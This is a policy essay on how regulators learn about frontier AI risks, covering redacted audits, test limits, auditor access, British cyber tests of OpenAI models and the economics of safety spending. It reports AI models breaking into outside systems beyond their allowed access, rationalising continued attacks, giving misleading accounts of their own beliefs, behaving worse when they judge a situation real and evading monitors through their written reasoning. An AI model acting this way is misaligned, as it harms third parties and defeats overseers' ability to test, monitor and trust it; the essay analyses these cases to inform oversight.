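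In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. Pip White (2026), who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but acknowledged that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity justifies keeping the report from the public but not from a parliamentary committee. He seems right, although each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

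Developers also stay silent to avoid lawsuits. A list of the books and websites in the training data would help authors who want to sue, and Anthropic's \$1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how expensive such lawsuits can be. This is the weakest reason from the public's point of view, since people want the list partly to find out whether the developer has wronged anyone. Security is a better reason. Anthropic published the record of one of its incidents and withheld the others to protect the organisations that its models had broken into.

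Secrecy is greatest for unreleased models, because they have no customers who might notice a problem. Outsiders sometimes gain access. METR studied the risk of AI agents acting on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. All four companies cooperated, and METR found few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. But a review of internal models can be out of date within a few months even if the company hides nothing. METR's study covered only the four weeks to 16 March, and the model behind the Hugging Face attack went through a key stage of its training in May and June.

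Access to internal information can change a reviewer's conclusion. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have checked this.

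Other information is missing because the developer doesn't have it either. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Publishing all of it would have let more people join the argument but probably would not have settled it.

Anthropic had complete records of what its models did when they attacked real targets, but it still misjudged the cause. In July it said the models had believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

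Regulators may lack information because a company keeps it secret, because nobody has it, or because the company has stored it but nobody has read it. In the third case, even an evaluator with access to everything the company knows can miss it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it generally presented its evidence clearly. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, but Anthropic discovered this only in August, so neither the company nor METR could take it into account.

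### What a test can show

Testing before release should reveal what a model can do, but testers find some abilities late because they can look only for dangers they have imagined. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal behaviour as bad as that in its incidents, partly because it had never tried an exercise that gave the model mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and no legitimate way to succeed.

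A test of a dangerous ability gives only a lower bound. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails, all the testers know is that it failed with their prompts and tools in the time they allowed. (Cheating and leaked answers are exceptions, since they can push a score above the model's real ability.)

Rare behaviour is easy to miss even with a good test. Agents took unauthorised action in about 8 percent of AISI's 122 runs. If each run had the same independent chance of this, someone who ran the exercise only ten times would have seen nothing wrong with probability

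$$\left(\frac{112}{122}\right)^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

AISI pooled the results of several models, so the figure for any one of them would differ. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search were much harder to find because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six.

Test results become less reliable when a model can recognise a test. Let $q$ be the share of test runs in which it does so, $r_1$ the rate at which it causes harm when it thinks it is in a test, and $r_2$ the rate when it thinks the situation is real. The testers then observe

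$$r = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2.$$

Suppose a model causes harm in 20 percent of the situations it classifies as real and 1 percent of those it classifies as tests, and it correctly classifies nine tests out of ten. Testers would observe harm in 2.9 percent of cases, about a seventh of the rate after release. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this figure without correcting it.

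A test can also overstate the danger, because a model may take more risks if it thinks nothing around it is real. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The result would be more reassuring if models could reliably tell a simulation from the real world, but Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation.

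Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also tested new monitoring programs on the records of its incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

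An official deciding whether to allow a release should therefore take a bad test result more seriously than a good one. A good result is some evidence that the model is safe, especially if several teams have tried hard to make it misbehave, but it is not proof.

### What companies do not know about the government

Xue Lan described ignorance on both sides, including companies that do not know what officials worry about most. An American example is the Trump administration's framework for overseeing advanced models. Axios reports that the White House sent companies a draft, received their changes and presented the final version at a meeting in early August. It did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies now have to work largely from memory. Even those at the meeting did not know how to contact the government about a new model, who would review it or which models the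 framework covered. According to one of Axios's sources, the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one.

A company in this position may report too little without meaning to hide anything, or it may report so much that a small office has to search thousands of pages for the one result that matters. Companies that were not at the meeting are even worse off, because they cannot read the rules at all. Publishing the framework would solve most of this problem at very little cost to the government, so it is much easier to fix than ignorance about what models can do.

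The events of 2026 partly support Xue's objection to the cat-and-mouse picture of regulation, in which companies know what they are hiding and officials know what to look for. OpenAI could not have hidden its role in the attack before 20 July because it did not know about it, and Anthropic did not know about its January incident for about seven months. Congress did not know what to ask for because it had never defined an AI incident. But the picture still fits the redacted evidence, the missing logs and the narrow date range that OpenAI set for its outside investigators, because in those cases a company knew something and decided who else could see it.

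A regulator that treats all missing information as concealment could make the problem worse. Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them, and it then had to tell the victims and the public. OpenAI's disclosures led to a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general within weeks. A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to report and would not have faced a penalty for hiding incidents.

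## Whether disclosure, outside testing and inspectors close the information gap

Disclosure is limited by what developers know and by what officials can understand and check. Governments could still learn much more than they do now by requiring safety and incident reports, protecting employees who speak up, having outsiders audit developers, running their own tests on models, or placing evaluators in developers' offices. The more access a method requires, the more it relies on scarce experts and the developer's cooperation.

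### What companies write about themselves

Officials can learn from safety frameworks and system cards which dangers a company tests for, what it found and why it released a model. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law on frontier models. Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan considers the transparency duties the easiest part to set up, because Congress could start from templates that companies, California and the EU already use.

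Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would write its own safety framework, report on how well it followed the framework, and decide what to remove from the public version of the report. An auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that the law should list what a report must contain, that the regulator should receive a confidential, unredacted copy, and that somebody should rule on disputed redactions. An official could compare the two copies to see whether the company had removed trade secrets or information that was merely embarrassing.

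Companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", its highest category of cyber risk, in its system card of 17 November. British government testers later supported this rating. However, an outsider with only the system card could not have told whether it was candid or selective. The fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggests that companies can become less open when nobody requires them to publish.

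### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Regulators can learn from incident reports what a model has done, which may be something no tester imagined. Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) attributes aviation's strong safety record to several overlapping measures, including design approval and mandatory incident reporting, and notes that near misses often give early warning of accidents. Because airlines have all these measures at once, their record cannot show how much reporting would achieve alone.

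A reporting law has to define an incident, which can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan found that four years later the government still had no settled definition of the incidents it covered. Officials may also miss incidents that fall outside the definition. OpenAI's June proposal would have required reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models". That wording might have left out the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because the model mainly responsible was for research only. Reporting also works poorly for downloadable models, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

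Employees can tell a regulator what a report leaves out, such as a test result that managers softened. Khan thinks whistleblower protection is among the easiest provisions to write, since American laws on corporate fraud and finance and California's SB 53 could serve as templates. But OpenAI's version would protect people who report "severe risks", a term it doesn't define. An engineer fired after reporting a problem might have to persuade a court that the danger had been severe enough, and an engineer who expected to lose such a case might not report the problem at all.

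California's whistleblower protections have been in force for less than a year, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Legal protection helps employees who recognise a danger but are afraid to report it. It helps much less when employees see the warning signs but do not realise how serious they are, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

### How far an auditor can see

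Outside auditors do not have to wait for an employee to come forward, but what they learn depends on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguished four main kinds of access.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: questions and answers only | Run tests and try to provoke bad behaviour | Why the model behaves as it does, and abilities that no prompt brought out |
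| Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probability of each possible word | Measure rare answers and search for weaknesses more efficiently | Most of the model's inner workings |
| White-box: the weights, and the ability to retrain the model | Look for suppressed abilities and study what happens inside the model | The training data and the company's decisions |
| Outside-the-box: documents, code, data and internal test results | Trace a fault to its source and check the company's methods | How the model behaves in situations the company did not record |

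Grey-box access is most useful for rare behaviour. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $a$ with $n$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a harmful answer is five tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.1. The model will then give that answer about once in 100,000 attempts, or about 100 times a day if users send the same prompt ten million times a day. An auditor who can only read answers has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it in 1,000 samples, but one who has the token probabilities can calculate the rate directly. The calculation works only for an answer the auditor has thought of, though, and a model could express the same thing in many other words.

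White-box access lets an auditor check for knowledge that a model's refusals hide. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses may still contain the answers, and the auditor can fine-tune it to find out. The result shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do if the company offered the model for download.

Access to the weights would not have revealed the configuration error that connected Anthropic's tests to the internet, because the error was in the test setup. An engineer with access to the server settings could have found it without looking at the model. Documents cannot replace testing, however. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, which provides evidence about how the actual system behaves with less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues accept that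 black-box tests are useful but object to relying on them alone.

Outside evaluators' access to models has improved slowly since 2024. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, while a select few received early or privileged access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's testers and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

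The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access for the largest advances or when the release decision depends on the result. But this requires somebody to judge how large an advance is before the evaluation meant to measure it. A regulator could avoid this by starting with grey-box access for every new frontier model and asking for more if the first results are worrying.

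Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and that one who works for several developers may carry knowledge between them. Companies can reduce the risk by letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or by showing them documents only in a supervised room. Financial auditors and security specialists hired to break into companies' systems already work under similar restrictions. These restrictions take staff time and will not stop every leak, but they weaken the argument that the need for secrecy rules out deep access.

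### Auditors and their clients

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, so that readers know how far to trust an audit's conclusions. At level one, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing a particular system and reads a limited number of internal documents. Level two adds grey-box access, the company's unredacted safety arguments and interviews with staff, and takes months or longer. Level three lasts several years and gives auditors white-box access and the authority to examine any area of concern. At level four, auditors could detect a company actively trying to deceive them.

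They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level-one audits, and expected level-two audits to become possible in the first half of 2026. Nobody could yet carry out audits at the two highest levels. Audits at the lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, so a regulator that relied on them would still be trusting the company not to lie.

An auditor's finding can also be correct but too narrow, or soon out of date. An auditor may test a company's public chatbot thoroughly and find it safe, but the company may also be running a research model with wider permissions, or may loosen a filter the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, state the assumptions behind each finding, and withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. They also want reports to have a standard structure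 and a shorter public version. That would help officials who cannot read hundreds of technical pages, though it would also give whoever writes the summary some power over what those officials notice.

Who pays the auditor may matter as much as access. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would find this hard to avoid, since there are only about five frontier developers by Khan's count. An auditor that earned its income equally from two of them would lose half of it if one left. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer, and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors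 that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Khan asks why governments should build a private auditing industry at all. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to examine, but with five developers a government agency could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and with more independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with new models, and they don't want one institution to control all AI oversight. Several of them work for organisations that perform such assessments, so their preference calls for some caution. Still, relying on one agency is risky if a new government can cut its budget or tell it to ignore problems.

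### What British testers learned about OpenAI's models

AISI, the British institute, has provided the best evidence that a government body can do this work. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed.

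| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault ended early | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title is the time of the fastest run.

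AISI's testers had deliberately left a way into its earlier practice networks. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through one of these, a small and weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The Zero Energy network had stronger defences and no planted route. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its practice networks before.

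This result supported OpenAI's own judgement of the danger. OpenAI considers a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Before December, the public had only the company's word that GPT-6.2 Astra met this standard. Twelve successes in twelve runs are hard to explain by luck, since a model with a true success rate of 75 percent would achieve that only about 3 percent of the time.

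AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it, with OpenAI's safeguards against helping hackers turned off. Turning them off was essential, because a refusal would have revealed little about what the model could do. The published result rests on what the models did in the network, which a tester can observe without seeing their weights. Black-box access can therefore be enough to prove that a dangerous ability exists, if the company removes the safeguards first. If the models had failed, AISI would have needed deeper access to judge whether the ability was absent.

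The test did not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test provides no evidence about how well they work. Thesis9 lists other limits. No security team was watching the network, so AISI could not tell whether defenders would have noticed and stopped the intrusion. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately. It has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so nobody can use the result to compare companies.

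The jump from no successes to complete success also makes progress look more sudden than it was. If a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, like the one in AISI's April test, it will finish the whole attack about 19 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent a step, it will finish about 85 percent of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, shows a more gradual improvement because its challenges vary in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. AISI's figure is more relevant to the danger because an attacker needs every step to work, but Irregular's is more useful for anticipating the next advance. This is a good reason to have more than one tester.

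It is less clear whether the testing changed the release. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests and extra vetting for people who wanted wider access. It might have done so anyway, since it had already warned that the model might reach the Critical level. The National Cyber Security Centre, another part of the British government, did act on the testing, telling organisations to reassess their ability to withstand attacks.

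### How much a testing agency can handle

The twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs probably cost around \$2,000 in total model usage, but building the network took five months. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A testing agency therefore has to keep designing harder tests, and its main constraint is the supply of experts who can do that.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is responsible for this work. Khan estimates that a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies funding of about \$100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current budget. If one expert costs \$400,000 a year with overheads, the current budget would pay for 25 people and the larger one for 250, with nothing left for computers or secure rooms. The European Commission's AI safety unit had about 40 people.

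AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about 15 a year. If each of the five frontier developers released an important new model every two months, there would be 30 a year, and Google released models much faster than that this autumn. An agency might not need to examine every variant in depth, but it would have to look at each one closely enough to decide whether to do so.

OpenAI's June proposal would eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, although CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes in a review of the proposal that the testing requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, and least when the agency was busiest.

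For example, suppose an agency has three teams, each evaluation takes a team four weeks, and the deadline is 30 days. The teams could complete 39 evaluations a year, more than the 30 models in the earlier estimate. But if six models arrived in the same week, the agency would finish three on time and the other three would go on sale without a completed evaluation. Developers often release models in response to one another, so such weeks are likely, and a company that feared a bad result could deliberately submit its model during one. Khan suggests giving an overloaded agency a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically. That would remove the incentive to wait for a busy week, but it would also delay honest companies because the government had not hired enough staff.

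Hiring is also difficult because few people outside the frontier developers know how to test their models. Special hiring powers, like those the US government used for its semiconductor programme, would speed up recruitment, but the agency would still pay less than the companies. It will therefore need people who used to work for the developers and may want to go back. A former OpenAI researcher might know where to look for a problem but hesitate to offend a future employer. Khan recommends waiting periods and rules that keep officials off cases in which they have an interest. Long waiting periods would discourage some of the best candidates, so an agency this short of experts should probably rely more on keeping staff off their former employers' cases and on publishing its methods for others to check.

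OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. But the company's June proposal would also have CAISI develop its methods with the developers. Khan accepts that the agency needs their knowledge but wants it to publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final decision. Otherwise a company could influence a test's result by shaping the method beforehand.

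### Evaluators inside the company

An agency that tests a finished model for four days sees little of how the company trained it or uses it internally. Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposed in the autumn, could see much more. They might have asked in June why OpenAI's staff on call did not stop the suspicious test, or connected the message board that one team had seen in May with the outage in July. They could also ask for a missing test while the company still had time to run it, which would help reveal facts that neither side yet knows.

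This is close to the third level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which they considered out of reach in January. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, too recently for anyone to know whether they find problems that other auditors miss. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can end their contracts, they have the same conflict of interest as other auditors, and they also spend every day with the people they are supposed to criticise. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where the authorities deferred too much to the company's own certification and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Evaluators would be more independent if an outside body appointed and paid them, especially if they moved to a different company every year or two.

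Evaluators also have to be free to pass on what they learn. An agreement kept METR from publishing some of Anthropic's evidence, and an embedded evaluator bound by a similar agreement could know nearly everything about a model without the government learning anything. A law could give evaluators the right to report serious concerns directly to a regulator without asking the company first, and protect the company's secrets by limiting who at the regulator may read the reports.

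## Who pays for prevention and who bears the harm

Embedded evaluators, harder tests and bigger agencies all cost money, and the companies that would have to pay are often not the ones a dangerous model would hurt. Xue Lan's remark about cost can be read as making this point. People also take it to mean that misusing AI costs much less than guarding against misuse, or that safety rules burden small firms too much. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

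### Why a developer may skip a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and lowers the probability of an accident by $\Delta p$. If the accident would cause a total loss of $L$, society gains from the precaution when

$$C < \Delta p \times L.$$

The developer looks only at the part of the loss it would pay itself, $L_d$. For the developer, the precaution is worth its cost only when

$$C < \Delta p \times L_d.$$

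A \$50 million precaution that lowers the chance of a \$100 billion loss by half a percentage point would reduce society's expected damage by \$500 million, ten times its cost. A developer that can lose at most \$5 billion would reduce its own expected loss by only \$25 million, so it does not take the precaution. It would have to bear at least \$10 billion of the loss to break even, and lawsuits cannot make a company pay more than it owns.

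Fear of losing future business may change the developer's mind. Suppose that after a disaster customers would leave or a government would ban its models, and the developer would lose another \$8 billion in future profits. The precaution would then save the developer \$65 million on average, so the developer would buy it. But customers and governments can punish a developer only if somebody traces the harm to its model. If the chance of that is 60 percent, the average saving falls to \$39 million and the developer again skips the precaution.

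A disaster could also lead to a ban on the whole industry. If a ban would cost five developers \$8 billion each in profits, a precaution by one of them would protect \$40 billion, but that developer would count only its own \$8 billion. The companies therefore have a reason to police one another. American nuclear operators set up a body to do this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Geopolitechs reports that Xue wants AI companies to learn from self-regulation in nuclear power and civil aviation. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because most American power companies at the time had a region to themselves, so one that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival.

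### How a race makes it worse

AI developers do have faster rivals. Suppose the \$50 million precaution also delays a release by a month, and a developer that releases first takes \$300 million of business from one that waits. If the precaution saves the developer \$65 million, as it does when somebody is sure to trace the harm, the results are as follows, in millions of dollars compared with both companies rushing.

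| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +15 | −285 |
| Developer rushes | +300 | 0 |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Yet both companies would be \$15 million better off if both waited than if both rushed, and the public would be much safer. A law that made both wait would achieve this result, which they cannot reach separately. Developers can therefore have an honest reason to ask for regulation, even if some also hope to capture it.

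The legal scholar Noam Kolt wrote in 2024 that developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. He contrasted them with civil engineers, who treat safety as an integral part of building a bridge.

Developers can resist the pressure, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work in September and Anthropic did when it postponed a training run. But both had recently disclosed embarrassing incidents, which had increased the damage another one was likely to do them. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do after a year without such incidents.

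Companies that use AI may move too fast for similar reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry chooses when to adopt a fast-improving technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Some industries could not switch back after a disaster. Waiting gives everyone time to learn whether the danger is real, but companies ignore the damage that others would suffer, so they adopt too early. In the model, a tax on using the technology would correct this:

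$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g}\,Q$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and $\eta$ is the probability that the industry could not switch back. The industry's output with the new technology is $Q$. The yearly damage to society is $\delta$ and the part the company would bear is $\gamma$, both as multiples of $Q$. Dividing by the discount rate $\rho$ minus the growth rate $g$ adds up the damage over all later years.

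In one of their illustrations, the probability of a disaster is 20 percent, the average wait for it is 20 years, and half of all industries could not switch back from the new technology. The discount rate is 4 percent and the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year. For an industry that would do damage worth four times its output and bear half of that damage itself, the formula gives a tax of about 71 percent of output. The tax is meant to deter adoption, and hardly any company would adopt the technology at that rate. The tax would fall as years passed without a disaster, and full adoption would take about 40 years.

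Acemoglu and Lensman chose these values to show how the model works, not to estimate how much anyone should spend on safety. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. If people instead learn mostly by using it, some early adoption is worthwhile.

Their model also shows why one tax rate for every industry may fail. Disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy and still be profitable for the social media company that spreads it. Such a company has little to lose itself, so it would adopt the technology early even if it paid the same tax as everyone else. That is why they would delay adoption in the riskiest industries.

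### What developers spend on safety

These calculations show why developers might spend too little on prevention, but not how much they actually spend. Kolt cites a finding that only about 2 percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. That figure is several years old and measures research papers rather than spending.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. Such a pledge is easy to break when only the company can see how it allocates its computing power.

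Even an accurate safety budget would be hard to interpret, because many precautions also help the company. Stronger security keeps rivals from stealing a model, and a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. A developer that ignores the public interest will still pay for a \$100 million security programme that protects \$150 million worth of trade secrets. Developers are more likely to skip a precaution that protects only the public, such as a long search for a rare biological danger. A developer could therefore spend a great deal on safety and still leave out a \$50 million precaution that would have spared society \$500 million in harm.

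### Cheap attacks and expensive defences

Cyberattacks offer the best current evidence on what misuse costs the attacker. Constantin reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's practice network, the median cost in model usage was \$168, and the fastest break-in cost about \$50. An attack on a real company would cost more, because a criminal would face safeguards and perhaps a security team, and would have to turn the break-in into money and avoid arrest.

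Criminals are already taking advantage of cheap AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency says attackers are combining software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. These programs search exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets at once.

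Cheaper attacks make it profitable to target firms that were once too small to interest a skilled hacker. If a small firm's data would bring a criminal \$20,000, an attack that costs \$10,000 breaks even only if it succeeds half the time, while one that costs \$168 breaks even if it succeeds once in 119 attempts.

Defending against the attack costs much more than carrying it out. Suppose a firm can halve its risk of a breach with a security upgrade that costs \$150,000 a year, almost 900 times the price of the attack. This difference between the cost of misusing a model and the cost of guarding against misuse is the misuse-prevention cost gap. Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on how much damage it prevents. If the firm has a 2 percent chance each year of a \$5 million breach, the upgrade saves only \$50,000 a year on average, which is less than it costs. If cheap attacks raise the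 chance to 10 percent, it saves \$250,000 and is worth buying. A wider cost gap can therefore make prevention more worthwhile, although people often cite the gap as a reason to think prevention is hopeless.

The attackers the NCSC saw exploited no new weaknesses, and established good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though future programs may be stealthier. But attackers now work faster, and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

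NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Part of the cost of defence therefore comes from maintenance that organisations put off before AI made the delay dangerous. They often put it off, just as developers skip precautions, because much of the damage would fall on others, such as customers and patients.

AI reduces some defence costs too. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. A software maker can spread the cost of a repair over all its customers. A \$50,000 repair that protects 100,000 customers would cost 50 cents per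 customer, although each would still have to install it. The NCSC's David Chismon nevertheless expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence systems are not yet reliable enough.

A developer can also try to stop misuse before it reaches a target, but honest users then bear part of the cost. Suppose a model receives ten million requests about computer security a day, 1,000 of them from criminals. A filter that stops 90 percent of the criminals' requests and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the others will block 900 criminal requests and about 100,000 honest ones a day. If each wrongful refusal wastes 50 cents of somebody's time, the filter costs honest users about \$18 million a year. It is still worthwhile if the average criminal request it stops would have done more than about \$56 of damage. But if the criminals simply move to another model,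 the filter prevents no harm and honest users still bear the cost.

### Can prevention cost more than the harm?

Taken literally, Xue's claim that preventing misuse costs far more than the potential harm can be true of small harms that are hard to stop. If it costs \$20 to check whether an image is fake and the average fake does \$2 of damage, checking every image is a waste of money. For larger harms, whether prevention is worthwhile depends on the risk and on what the spending would achieve.

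In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the cost of prevention with the harm avoided in the worst case. He starts from the value of about \$10 million per life that American agencies use when setting safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth \$100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 percent, although he accepts that the comparison has many limits.

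If a country spends a share $s$ of its GDP on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction, the best share satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V.$$

The risk is $\delta$, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 percent. $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, which is about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the product $\delta\eta V$ is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

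Jones's fuller model gives higher figures. In its main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

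| Assumptions | Average best spending, share of GDP | Simulations in which the best spending is zero | Simulations in which it is at least 1 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2 percent; only people alive today count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| The same risk; a future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0 and 10 percent; only people alive today count | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

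The simulations in which spending nothing is best come close to Xue's literal claim. Most of them combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Anyone who accepts the claim for catastrophic risks therefore has to argue that the danger is tiny or that safety work hardly helps. Xue does not seem to believe either, since he recommends more safety research.

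Governments should not treat these averages as a budget. Jones chose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of spending removes. Each simulation also calculates the best amount to spend if the true risk is known, but a government has to choose an amount without knowing it. One percent of American GDP is roughly \$290 billion a year, about 29,000 times the budget of the government's AI testing centre, and it is hard to see how anyone could spend that much on AI safety well at short notice. The model supports a large increase in spending more strongly than it supports any particular amount.

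Jones does not settle who should pay. He notes that AI companies' decisions have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Every developer would pay such a tax, so a careful company would not fall behind its rivals by contributing. Hospitals and universities that use the same chips would pay it too, unless lawmakers exempted them.

### What the EU's rules cost

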